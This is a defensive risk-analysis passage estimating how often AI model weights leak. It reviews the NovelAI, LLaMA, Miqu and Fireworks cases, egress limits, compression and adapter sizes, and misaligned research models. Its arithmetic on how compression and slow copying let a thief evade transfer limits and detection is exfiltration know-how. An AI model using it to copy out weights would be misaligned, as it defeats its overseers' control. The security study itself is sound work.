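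The third number has the least evidence behind it. There are three known or alleged cases, those of Ding, Li and Fraiture, and none is known to have involved weights. With so few cases, the upper 95 per cent limit on the chance that a case involves weights is 63 per cent, because (1 − 0.63)^3 is about 0.05, so the cases rule out very little. Better reasons to expect a low number are that weights are harder to carry than documents, and that an engineer who moves to a competitor usually has more use for knowing how to train a model than for a copy of the former employer's model.

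If the chance is one in ten, a company where 1,000 people can reach the weights would expect 1,000 × 0.0002 × 0.1, or 0.02 insider leaks a year. A research group where a dozen people can reach a deliberately misaligned model would expect 0.00024. If only one theft in ten becomes known, these estimates rise tenfold, to 0.2 and 0.0024. The research group's estimate is lower only because fewer people have access, so it holds only if nobody else can copy the file. If the model is on a shared server that 300 colleagues can read, the estimate rises twenty-five-fold.

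## Model weights that have leaked: NovelAI, LLaMA, Miqu and Fireworks AI

The insider cases at Google and xAI involved documents and source code, but weights have leaked from other companies. Four clear cases were public by early December 2026: an image model from NovelAI in October 2022, Meta's LLaMA in March 2023, a Mistral model that appeared under the name Miqu in January 2024, and customers' models at Fireworks AI in October 2026. Two other models leaked shortly before their makers planned to publish them. Four cases are too few to estimate a precise rate, but they show how weights leak, and some of those routes exist only at companies that give copies to other people.

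### NovelAI, October 2022

NovelAI is a subscription service that generates stories and images, including many anime-style images. Anlatan, the small American company behind it, launched the image generator on 3 October 2022. Three days later, an intruder broke into the company's GitHub account and other code repositories, and the stolen files soon appeared on public file-sharing networks. The launch probably drew attention to the company, but it is unclear from the dates when the intruder first got in.

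Anlatan's own complaints show that it lost a model as well as source code in the break-in, though some accounts describe a leak of source code only. In a takedown notice that GitHub (2022) published at the end of November, the company wrote that it had caught one user distributing "our model and development code" for the second time. A small company may keep its weights, or the passwords to them, beside its code, so other thefts recorded as source-code leaks could include weights that nobody mentioned.

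The model was small by today's standards. One copy, which SurpassHR labels as the NovelAI leak in *ModelBackup / NAI.ckpt*, is 4.27 GB, about the size of a film. Because the uploader is anonymous, the page is evidence of little beyond the file's size.

Anlatan asked GitHub to remove one repository and 23 forks of it. According to the notice, the repository contained some of the company's server code and links to the leaked software. Removing it would make the weights harder to find but wouldn't delete copies people already had. The repository's name suggests that, within two months of the theft, its owner had made the stolen model easier to run by adapting the software for graphics cards with little memory.

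The company seems to have complained about the leak elsewhere too. In the discussion thread *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, which concerns another anime image model, a user posted what looks like a complaint from Anlatan to Google, dated 12 November 2022, about leaked checkpoint files. Other users dismissed the post as spam. It includes reference numbers from Lumen, a public archive of takedown requests, which a forger would be unlikely to add, but the GitHub notice is much better evidence.

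Anlatan released the weights itself in August 2024, 22 months after the theft, according to the commit history of NovelAI's *nai-anime-v1-full*. By then the company had newer models to sell, so it had lost control of this one for most of its commercial life. On the model's page, NovelAI calls it "our oldest anime model" and offers it for research and personal use.

### LLaMA, March 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023. *Runaway LLaMA* gives the four sizes as 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the four models together take up about 236 GB, and the largest takes up 130 GB.

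LLaMA was a *gated release*, in which a developer gives weights to approved recipients under terms that forbid passing them on. CyberScoop reported that Meta offered the files to researchers and decided on each application separately. On 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted a torrent of the files on the anonymous message board 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. People who download a torrent also pass pieces of it to one another, so there is no central copy for the owner to remove.

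Someone then proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's GitHub page for LLaMA, saying it would save bandwidth. Analytics India Magazine reported that a second proposal linked to another set of the weights. By 6 March, The Verge was interviewing a programmer, shawwn, about whether he had downloaded the models and got them running.

The LLaMA leak most likely came from an approved recipient. Analytics India Magazine wrote that the person who posted the torrent had left in a unique identifier that Meta included to trace leakers. If so, the copy came from one approved download. But Meta's statement, reproduced in Slashdot's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, refers to people who "tried to circumvent the approval process". That could also describe an outsider who borrowed a researcher's download link or applied under a false identity. Meta did not publicly name anyone.

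The LLaMA case would not count as a leak if Meta had leaked the model on purpose, but it probably didn't. Meta later had GitHub take down a tool by shawwn for downloading the weights, which it had no reason to do if it wanted them to spread. One Slashdot commenter wondered whether the leak was a publicity stunt, since Meta had left the torrent link on its GitHub page for days, but a slow response to a prank is poor evidence of that.

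Meta publicly defended its approach, saying that it had shared LLaMA in the same way as its earlier language models and that the strategy balanced responsibility and openness. In July 2023 it released the successor, Llama 2, to almost anyone who accepted a licence. Meta therefore did not mean to keep LLaMA secret for long, and may have guarded it less closely as a result.

Two earlier gated releases led to no well-known leak and belong in the comparison too. From May 2022, Meta gave researchers OPT-175B, a larger model than LLaMA, on request. In 2019, OpenAI shared the full version of GPT-2 with four research organisations before publishing it.

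One plausible reason is the number of recipients, which matters in the same way as the number of employees with access. If each recipient independently has a one in a thousand chance of passing the file on, the chance of a leak is 0.4 per cent with four recipients and 63 per cent with 1,000. Meta said in July 2023 that it had received more than 100,000 requests for LLaMA. It did not say how many it had approved in the first week, so nobody outside the company can calculate the chance per recipient.

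### Miqu, January 2024

Miqu came from Mistral, a French AI developer. An anonymous user uploaded it in late January 2024, and it spread through 4chan. Some people guessed that Mistral had secretly released it itself, because the company was known for releasing models without announcement. A few days later, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote in a post that VentureBeat reproduced that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked it.

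Mistral had given the customer a *quantised* copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Quantising makes the file smaller and usually makes the model slightly less accurate. Miqu has 70 billion weights, so an uncompressed copy would take up 140 GB. The largest leaked version used between five and six bits per weight, so it took up roughly 44 to 53 GB.

Mensch called Miqu an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 to start working with a few customers. Even so, the compressed copy that leaked was one of the strongest models the public could download. The Decoder reported that in most early tests it equalled or beat Mixtral, the best model Mistral had openly released, and that on one benchmark only GPT-4 did better.

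Mensch said that training finished on the day Mistral released its first public model, 27 September 2023, so the customer could have had the finished model for at most four months before it leaked. Mensch did not publicly demand the file's removal, and he joked on the page hosting it that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral.

The person who leaked Miqu worked for one of the developer's customers. A laboratory that estimates insider risk from its own access lists would leave such people out. If 50 of a developer's staff can access a checkpoint, and the developer gives a copy to a customer where another 200 people can access it, most of the insider risk is at the customer, and the developer knows very little about how the customer protects its files.

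The leaked copy also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help the owner trace it. If Analytics India Magazine is right about LLaMA's identifier, both models leaked despite being traceable. Tracing may have helped Mistral find the source within days, though Mensch did not say how the company found it. Tracing shows the owner whom to blame and may deter other recipients, but it does not recover the weights.

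### Models that came out early

In July 2024, the largest version of Llama 3.1 appeared on 4chan just before Meta released it. According to GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*, the files took up almost 820 GB and had been accidentally exposed in a Hugging Face repository. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* gives the official release date as 23 July and ranks the model second at release among the 67 Epoch AI tracked at the time. It came closer to the best model of its time than the other leaked models did, but Meta was about to release it for free.

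The image model Stable Diffusion had also leaked on 4chan, after its makers shared it with researchers in August 2022 but before they released it to everyone.

Under a strict definition, both were leaks, because people got the files before the holder meant them to. But they are weak evidence about how well a company guards a file it never intends to publish. Preparing a release means copying the weights to public-facing systems and giving more people access, and staff who expect the file to be public within days have less reason to be careful. The count of four therefore excludes them. Including them would also require including the many models that companies prepared for release without an early leak.

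### Fireworks AI, October 2026

NovelAI, Meta and Mistral had trained the models that leaked. Fireworks AI, an American company, trains and runs models for other businesses on its servers, so it holds weights that belong to its customers. When announcing new investment, Fireworks (2026) named Uber and Shopify as customers and said that businesses were increasingly building specialised systems on open models. In such cases anyone can download the original model, and only what the customer's training added is secret.

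#### What the company disclosed, and when

On 6 October 2026, Fireworks found that somebody was using its internal credentials without permission. It began notifying customers the next day and published its first bulletin on 9 October. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) summarises the company's disclosures. The intruder had reached settings for evaluation jobs in a limited number of customer accounts. These included API keys and tokens, which let one program log in to another. Fireworks said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customers' models or datasets.

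Then, on 23 October, a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines was itself breached. The next day, an intruder used the provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and run an unauthorised program there, which exposed more customer data. A person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that tens of thousands of files were involved, some containing customer data (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026).

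On 9 November, Fireworks published an update based on an investigation with Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks. The intruder had accessed billing records and, in a limited set of accounts, secrets, datasets and "incomplete model weights". A month earlier, the company had seen no evidence of access to customers' models.

Nothing suggests that the first bulletin was dishonest. Investigators need time to go through logs, and Fireworks reported what it knew after three days. But statements like this are often the only public evidence of whether an intruder took weights, and many companies never publish a follow-up. If Fireworks had stopped after its first bulletin, its case would count as an intrusion in which the weights stayed safe.

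#### What "incomplete" might mean

The phrase could mean that the intruder got only some of a model's files, since developers usually split a large model into several. Those files would be close to useless without the rest. It could also mean that the intruder got a checkpoint from a training run that had not finished. That would be a whole working model, perhaps only slightly worse than the final version.

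Two Chinese-language reports translated the phrase differently. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) used a word meaning "not whole", while *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) used one meaning "unfinished". Fireworks' English wording supports either reading. Fireworks also did not mention file sizes, model names or how many customers' weights the intruder reached. If the original models were open, even a small file could matter, because someone with a customer's changes may be able to add them to a public copy.

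The Fireworks intruders may have accessed model weights without copying them. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the criminals stole data, but the descriptions of the weights refer only to access. Someone who can read a file can usually copy it, and investigators often cannot prove that an intruder did not. The case belongs in the count, although nobody has reported seeing the weights since.

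#### One leak or two

Reports also differ on which intrusion exposed the weights. The Bloomberg report in Claims Journal links them to the early October intrusion that used stolen credentials, and mentions only customer data in connection with the cloud provider. Greig's report lists datasets and other AI-related data after describing the second intrusion. Stolen credentials are the more likely route because the Bloomberg report is more specific.

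The same intruder may have been behind both intrusions. Fireworks wrote in the update that "the unauthorized third party" had used the cloud provider, which suggests it meant the party from the earlier breach. But according to Claims Journal, the company linked a criminal group to the early October incident and did not say who was responsible for the later one. Only one of the two intrusions has been reported as connected to weights, so counting a single leak is safer.

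That leak may have involved several customers, each of which could reasonably say that its own model had leaked. Counting Fireworks as one organisation with one event fits the lab-year as a unit. But a host with more than 10,000 customers then contributes no more exposure than a developer that keeps its weights on its own machines, even though a single intrusion at the host can reach many companies' models.

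#### Thieves who wanted something else

Fireworks linked the activity to *LLMjacking*, in which criminals steal access to language models and resell it while the victim pays the bill. According to Greig's summary of research by Google's threat intelligence group and its subsidiary Mandiant, investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day. At some organisations the total reached $1 million before anyone cut off the thieves. The criminals mainly look for tokens and credentials, and some groups specialise in breaking in, then hand the access to others who sell it.

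For that business, a working key is worth more than a customer's half-trained model, which the thief would have to pay to run. Whoever took the weights was probably searching for keys. A file that nobody is looking for can still leak if it is stored on the same systems as something criminals want. Because of this, and because some thieves want an audience, a deliberately misaligned model's low commercial value is not reliable protection.

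The stolen access may also have led into other companies. Uber reported that someone had used its vendor's valid credentials to read driver's licence data from a cloud environment Uber had built for the vendor, without triggering its alerts. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, said that a key it had issued to Fireworks gave access to a store of records from its coding agents. Those records contained more credentials, which led to a tampered version of a Claude Code extension that Cursor's systems served for about 11 hours. David notes that both companies trace their incidents to Fireworks, but that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused both.

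Neither company reported losing weights this way. But a developer that lets a supplier read its checkpoints is exposed to the same problem, because a thief using the supplier's key may look like the supplier and not set off the developer's alarms.

Fireworks replaced credentials, removed unnecessary privileges and isolated the affected systems. According to 杨, it also moved some training jobs to a more protected environment and temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading certain datasets themselves. The company said it detected the second intrusion on the day it happened and had seen no successful intrusion into its customer-facing systems since 25 October. It has not explained how the internal credentials were compromised, and its investigation continues.

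### Intrusions without a reported loss of weights

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that he had taken details of the company's technology from a forum where employees discussed their work, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and they believed he was a private individual with no link to a foreign government.

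This is evidence that an intruder can get into a leading laboratory without reaching the weights, as one would expect if the company keeps them on separate systems, and that a laboratory can keep an intrusion quiet for more than a year. OpenAI might have acted differently if it had lost a model, but the reasons its executives reportedly gave, that no customer data or foreign government was involved, could apply equally to the theft of a checkpoint.

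A different kind of failure, unauthorised use, reportedly affected Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so that they could strengthen their security before a wider release. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that an unauthorised group had been using the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a claim of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, considered a leak nearly inevitable because he estimated that thousands of people across those companies had access.

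Fortune and Lindner both called this a leak, but nobody reported that the group had the weights. Its members could query the model while the weights stayed on servers they did not control. A company can end such access by closing an account or changing a key, whereas Meta could not withdraw LLaMA from the people who had downloaded it. Still, the restriction failed in a familiar way. If Anthropic had sent each partner a copy of the model to run on its own machines, an equally careless vendor might have leaked the weights.

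Hugging Face also had an intrusion in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system and reports unauthorised access to internal datasets and credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, but that does not show whether anyone copied private ones. It was still assessing the effect on customers' data when it wrote the disclosure.

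Counting every headline about "model theft" would overstate how many models have leaked. The OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes an accusation that Chinese firms used large networks of accounts to extract Claude's capabilities. The firms allegedly collected Claude's answers rather than its model files, so the case does not count as a leak of weights.

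As of early December 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not publicly disclosed any theft of their weights. Meta's known leaks were LLaMA and the early copy of Llama 3.1.

### How the four cases compare

| Case | Route | Size of the files | Time to a public copy | Holder's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, October 2022 | Intruder | 4.27 GB for one model | About 3 days after launch | Takedown requests, then its own release in 2024 |
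| LLaMA, March 2023 | Probably an approved recipient | About 236 GB for four models | 7 days after applications opened | Defended gated release and had a download tool removed |
| Miqu, January 2024 | Employee of a customer | Roughly 44 to 53 GB for the largest version | At most 4 months after training ended | Confirmed the leak without publicly demanding removal |
| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Intruder, probably with stolen credentials | Not disclosed | No public copy known | Notified customers, replaced credentials and isolated systems |

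Two of the four leaks came through people who were, or probably were, entitled to have the file, and the other two came through intruders. Four cases are too few to show that the two routes are equally common, since this split is compatible with entitled recipients accounting for anywhere from 7 to 93 per cent of leaks.

It also hides a large difference in exposure. Intruders could steal from any developer with unreleased weights, but only a few developers have sent such weights to outsiders under restrictions. Two leaks from that smaller group suggest that sharing a file is considerably riskier than keeping it. Some weights, such as GPT-2's in 2019, were shared without leaking, so a leak is not inevitable. Nobody has a full list of private arrangements between developers and customers, so the rate of leaks per arrangement is unknown.

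None of the four leaks came through a developer's own employee, but with so few cases, employees could still account for up to 53 per cent of leaks (the upper 95 per cent confidence limit). An employee who takes weights to a new job also has reason to keep them private, so such leaks would be under-represented among known cases even if they were common.

These cases are only partly comparable to a leak of a well-guarded checkpoint. NovelAI was a young company with a small staff, Meta and Mistral had given copies to others, and Fireworks held other people's models on systems that customers and suppliers could reach. There is no public case of someone taking a leading model's weights from a developer that kept them entirely to itself. That may mean such developers guard their weights well, or that a successful thief stayed quiet.

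### What the list leaves out

The NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu leaks became known because somebody posted the files for anyone to download. The Fireworks leak did not become known that way, but the intruder had reached customer data. If a thief never posted the files and the company had nobody to notify, the theft would probably not appear on the list.

The law does little to make such leaks public. California's frontier AI act, which the governor signed in September 2025, requires large developers to report certain safety incidents to the state. As passed, it covers the theft of weights only if the theft results in death or injury, so a developer that discovers a theft with neither result has no duty to report it under that rule. The reports are also confidential.

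Leaks of less famous models are also likely to be missed. Journalists noticed Miqu because it was unusually good, and people worked out where it came from only after speculating publicly about it. If an employee of a hospital supplier uploads a mediocre model for reading X-rays, perhaps nobody will recognise it as stolen. Leaked research checkpoints are also hard to spot, since a stranger who finds one on a public site will usually assume that its makers put it there.

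RAND counted fewer leaks in 2024, one definite and one debatable, because it included only models that were among the best of their time. Under a broader definition, there were at least four leaks up to December 2026. The true number may be higher, and estimating it requires separate evidence about how many thefts companies detect and disclose.

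## How file size changes the odds

Model weights are far larger than most of the files companies lose, and many people think this makes them easier to protect from theft. RAND assumes this in its report, on the grounds that leading models take up terabytes and will keep growing. A model's architecture, by contrast, is small enough for an engineer to memorize and take elsewhere. If size does protect weights, a leak rate based on source code is too high for them. How much too high depends on how long the weights take to copy and whether anyone notices in that time.

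Large file sizes have not stopped leaks so far. The largest version of Llama 3.1 leaked at almost 820 GB, but Meta was about to publish it, so the leak did not test a system built to stop large transfers. The source-code thefts are a better test. Lapsus$ released about 190 GB of Samsung's files, which is more than a model with 70 billion weights takes up.

### How long a model takes to copy

Two formulas cover most of the arithmetic:

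size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

transfer time = size ÷ transfer rate

*Parameters* here means a model's weights, which developers commonly store in two bytes each. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, has about 14 billion parameters, so it should take up about 28 GB. PaddleNLP's *Qwen2.5-14B Files* lists eight weight files that total about 27 GB, close to that estimate.

A connection of 1 gigabit a second carries 125 MB a second. An *egress limit* caps how much data can leave a network in a given time. The table compares the open connection with a hypothetical limit of 1 MB a second:

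| Parameters | Size at 2 bytes each | Time at 1 gigabit a second | Time at 1 MB a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 1 GB | 8 seconds | 17 minutes |
| 32 billion | 64 GB | 9 minutes | 18 hours |
| 1 trillion | 2 TB | 4.4 hours | 23 days |

Without a limit, an intruder could copy even the trillion-parameter model overnight. Size therefore gives little protection until somebody restricts the connection.

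A slow transfer also has to run into an alarm. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, use a simple model of this. If the defender has a probability *p* of detecting the theft each day, and copying takes *T* days, then

P(thief finishes undetected) = (1 − *p*)^*T*

With the 1 MB limit in place, if *p* is 5 per cent, the thief finishes copying the trillion-parameter model 31 per cent of the time, the 32-billion-parameter model 96 per cent of the time, and the smallest model almost always. If *p* is 50 per cent, the trillion-parameter model is practically safe, but the thief still gets the 32-billion-parameter model 60 per cent of the time.

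The formula assumes that the chance of detection is the same every day and that part of a model is worth little. In practice, the daily chance of detection depends on how fast the thief copies the model. Someone who used a tenth of the allowance would need 231 days for the largest model but would be harder to notice on any given day. A thief who used all of it would leave no room for legitimate traffic, and users would probably complain.

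### Smaller copies

The 2 TB figure assumes two bytes per parameter, but a usable copy can be much smaller. At four bits (half a byte) per parameter, the trillion-parameter model shrinks to 500 GB. A thief can copy that out in under six days at 1 MB a second, and with a 5 per cent daily chance of detection, succeeds 74 per cent of the time instead of 31. The holder may already have made the smaller copy. Brown and colleagues note that companies commonly run models at a half or a quarter of their original size, and the leaked copy of Miqu was compressed.

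Brown and colleagues argue that thieves could compress weights 16 to 100 times, cutting a transfer from months to days. Their evidence is better for the lower figure. They shrank a model with 1.5 billion parameters 16-fold and lost 1.6 per cent of accuracy on a standard knowledge test. For a 70-billion-parameter model, they suggest 160-fold may be possible, but they infer this from how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, which is weaker evidence than a test of the model's answers. Sixteen-fold compression alone would reduce 2 TB to 125 GB, which would take 35 hours to transfer at 1 MB a second. A laboratory should therefore base its transfer limit on the size of the smallest copy that would still be useful to a thief.

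### How laboratories use egress limits

An egress limit is attractive because it does not depend on how the intruder got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), a paper on compressing the text that models write, points out that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB through its network.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes one such system. The company introduced more than 100 new security controls with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, including limits on the data leaving the systems that hold the model's weights. Security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. Anthropic also says that setting up the limits forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect other problems.

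Anthropic called the limits "preliminary" and expected them to become low enough over time to make it very difficult to get the weights out before being detected. This implies that they were not yet that low in May 2025. The report gives no figure for the limit, so outsiders cannot work out how many days a theft would take. It also lists reducing exceptions and bypasses to Anthropic's controls as continuing work. Exceptions matter because a developer has to move its own weights between data centres, and a limit protects very little if there is one fast route around it. Anthropic thought it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

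A tight limit on outgoing data is difficult mainly because customers' answers have to leave the data centre. Brown and colleagues assume that a typical user of a text-only service receives ten pages a day, or roughly 30 KB. A limit of 1 MB a second allows 86 GB a day, enough for nearly three million such users. A service with 100 million users would send out 3 TB a day, more than the whole trillion-parameter model, and images or speech would add far more. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* offers a partial remedy, which is to compress the answers. Text compresses better than weights do, so a laboratory could then lower the limit without cutting customers off.

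A model with few users could have a much tighter limit. A dozen researchers who each read ten pages a day need about 360 KB a day in total, and at that rate copying out even a 1 GB model would take more than seven years. In theory, then, size can protect even a small model well. But the researchers would have to work entirely through a text window, and people who study a misaligned model often want to look inside it, which usually requires having the weights on a machine they control.

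#### One kilobyte against two terabytes

Egress limits don't protect small amounts of information, because any connection that lets a company do business can also carry out a kilobyte. Dean's forecast compares 1 KB of technical secrets a month with 2 TB of weights and describes the difference as around a million times. The actual ratio is two billion, but the error makes no practical difference.

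Dean's figure for weights is more useful for working out how low a limit has to be. Moving 2 TB in a month takes only 0.77 MB a second, so the table's limit of 1 MB a second would not prevent it. Dean rates a company's protection by whether it can withstand attempts to steal a leading model in under two months. For the transfer alone to take two months, the limit would have to be below about 0.4 MB a second, or 0.1 MB a second if the thief takes a copy a quarter of the size. Dean considers restricting fast connections out of data centres the main challenge in reaching the third of five levels of protection, which is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders.

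RAND expected leading models to grow substantially, but Dean forecasts that they will grow only until early 2027 and then shrink, as AI-driven research finds ways to get the same ability from fewer parameters. If Dean is right, a limit that is tight enough today will have to be lowered later.

### Misaligned research models are often small

Much of the published work on deliberately misaligned models concerns *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or harmful medical advice, begins to misbehave on unrelated questions. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner et al., 2025) demonstrates this in models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, these models take up 1 to 64 GB.

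Later work mostly stays in or near that range. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 deliberately altered models of roughly 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) used models of 14 to 32 billion. The misaligned models in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) had 7 to 20 billion parameters, or in some cases 70 billion. The largest of these models would take under 20 minutes to copy at 1 gigabit a second.

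Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained twelve open models on insecure code, the largest with 671 billion parameters. Only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned consistently. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the effect as robust across model sizes. The disagreement may be partly because Turner and colleagues wrote new training data to get a stronger effect, although Schreiber and Goldstein found the link with size in medical data too. If Schreiber and Goldstein are right, researchers who want a dependable effect will move to larger models, and the largest in their study takes up 1.3 TB.

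The published models may also be a poor sample of the ones worth guarding. Li and colleagues posted theirs online for anyone to download. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) also released its 56 models, which were built with hidden behaviours, such as secret political loyalties, so that others could practise finding them. These models cannot leak because they are already public. A laboratory that keeps a misaligned model secret may well have made it from its best commercial model, in which case the two are the same size.

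### Adapters

Even when a misaligned model is very large, its differences from a harmless one may fit in a small file. Researchers often leave the original model unchanged and train an *adapter*, a set of changes added to its weights. Schreiber and Goldstein did this with all their models, including the largest, and Sheshadri and colleagues did it with theirs.

Adapters are small because of how they store the changes. A model keeps its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. Changing every number in a matrix with *K* rows and *N* columns takes *K* × *N* new numbers. The usual kind of adapter builds the change by multiplying two much thinner matrices, whose width, *r*, is called the *rank*:

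numbers in the adapter = *r* × (*K* + *N*)

At rank 1, the thin matrices are two lists of numbers. Multiplying every number in one list by every number in the other fills the whole matrix.

Turner and colleagues found that a single rank-1 adapter could make a 14-billion-parameter model broadly misaligned. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the set-up on Qwen2.5-14B and also got misaligned answers, though they found the effect sensitive to superficial features of the training data. Most of the model's weights are in feed-forward matrices with dimensions of 5,120 and 13,824, according to its configuration file on Hugging Face. A rank-1 adapter on one of these matrices has 5,120 + 13,824 = 18,944 numbers, which take up about 38 KB at two bytes each. The full matrix has 71 million numbers, and the whole model is more than 700,000 times the size of the adapter.

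A 38 KB file is more like Dean's kilobyte of secrets than a set of weights in how easily it can be stolen. It fits in an email and takes about 0.04 seconds to send at 1 MB a second. Even under the very strict limit for a dozen researchers, 360 KB a day, sending it would take less than three hours.

Most research adapters are larger. Rao and colleagues also trained a rank-32 adapter on all the main matrices in the model's 48 layers, which would be about 275 MB. The adapters in *AuditBench* have rank 64 and modify a 70-billion-parameter model. A rank-64 adapter covering all of that model's main matrices would be about 1.7 GB, compared with 140 GB for the full model, and would take 28 minutes to transfer at 1 MB a second.

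Researchers will probably keep using adapters because they take less compute to train and sometimes work better. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 3.4 per cent of the time when trained through an adapter, and 0.3 per cent when all its weights were retrained. But full retraining also worked well when the training data was harmful medical advice.

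An adapter is useless without the model it was made for. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) describes an adapter whose makers trained it on Llama 3 but listed it for use with Llama 3.1. On the newer model it produced visible but meaningless changes, even though the two versions are closely related. A stolen adapter's value therefore depends on whether the thief can get the base model. If the base is public, as with Llama and Qwen, the thief can download it, and losing the adapter amounts to losing the whole misaligned model. If the base is a laboratory's own secret model, the thief has to steal that too, so any protection on the large base model file also protects the adapter.

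### Adjusting a borrowed rate

The adjustment for size applies mainly to intruders who copy files over a network. An employee who can plug in a drive can carry 2 TB out in a pocket. Size does not hinder a licensed recipient, who already has the file. It also offers little protection when someone means to upload the file but sends it to the wrong place.

For intrusions, the borrowed rate can be multiplied by the chance that the thief finishes. Suppose again that the defender has a 5 per cent chance of noticing each day, and that the thief takes a quarter-sized copy:

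| What the thief wants | No effective limit | Limit of 1 MB a second | Limit of 0.1 MB a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters (500 GB) | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| 32 billion parameters (16 GB) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Rank-1 adapter (38 KB, uncompressed) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The 5 per cent is an assumption, and a laboratory that watches its traffic closely could do much better. But the pattern holds over a wide range of values. A tight, enforced limit justifies a large reduction in the estimated odds that a leading model leaks, here about twentyfold. A loose limit justifies only a small reduction, and without a limit there is almost no reason for one.

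The twentyfold discount applies only to the risk from intruders, so it lowers a developer's total leak risk by less than a factor of twenty. If intruders account for half of the total, the discount lowers it by slightly less than half. The estimate for a group that keeps a small misaligned model, or an adapter for a public one, on an ordinary research server should include no discount for size.

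## How attacker interest and access controls change the odds

An intruder could copy most research models within minutes, but would first have to attempt the theft and get past the holder's defences. How often attackers try to steal a file depends largely on their interest in it, and how often they succeed depends in large part on access controls. A leak rate estimated from source code reflects how much attackers wanted that code and how well its owners guarded it, and both can differ for a checkpoint.

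### Who would want a leading model

States have the strongest reasons to steal a model checkpoint. A government with the weights could strip out the model's safeguards and use it for espionage or weapons research without the developer seeing any of it. States also have the means. RAND cites a newspaper report that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and testimony in which the FBI's director implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. Those figures cover targets of every kind, so they show capacity but give little evidence of how often anyone tries to steal weights.

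A rival developer may prefer to steal secrets other than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares stolen weights with stolen *algorithmic insights*, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Weights give a thief a working model at once, with no research of his own. An insight can improve every model he trains afterwards, but only if he has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Insights are therefore more useful than weights to a well-equipped rival, and less useful to an attacker without those resources.

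Criminals mostly want money, and stolen access to a model can be worth more to them than the weights, as in the Fireworks AI case. Hobbyists rarely break into anything, but they copy whatever appears online, which is why LLaMA and Miqu could not be recalled once one person had posted them.

### Who would want a model trained to misbehave

Attackers' interest in a model organism (a model deliberately trained to behave badly for research) depends on which model researchers built it from. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a commentary on the models that companies use internally, lists model organisms among those that may need stronger protection than a company's public models. A model organism built from a laboratory's best model probably keeps most of that model's abilities. A thief could try to train the bad behaviour away, or might not mind it. Estimates of how likely such a checkpoint is to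 leak should therefore not be lowered on the assumption that attackers have little interest in it.

A small misaligned model built on a public base has almost no resale value, because anyone who wants a badly behaved model can get one legally. Researchers have published their methods, the training is cheap, and anyone can download the models that Li et al. and Sheshadri et al. released.

Notoriety could still attract thieves who want an audience, as Lapsus$ did, and an extortionist might expect a famous laboratory to pay to avoid headlines about its secret "evil" AI. Other thieves take whatever they find, as the Fireworks intruder may have done. None of the four known leaks of weights involved a deliberately misaligned model, but this is weak evidence that such models are unlikely to leak, because few groups have held them for long and a stranger might not recognise a leaked one.

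One way to handle the disagreement is to split the rate in two:

thefts per year = thefts by people who want this file + thefts by people who take what they find

Suppose a laboratory expects 0.02 thefts of a particular checkpoint a year, three quarters of them by people who targeted it. If nobody wants the file, the rate falls to 0.005, a fourfold reduction. Lowering it further would require better defences. These numbers are invented, because no dataset separates targeted from untargeted thefts of model weights. Low interest does less to prevent accidental leaks than thefts, because somebody only has to stumble on the file.

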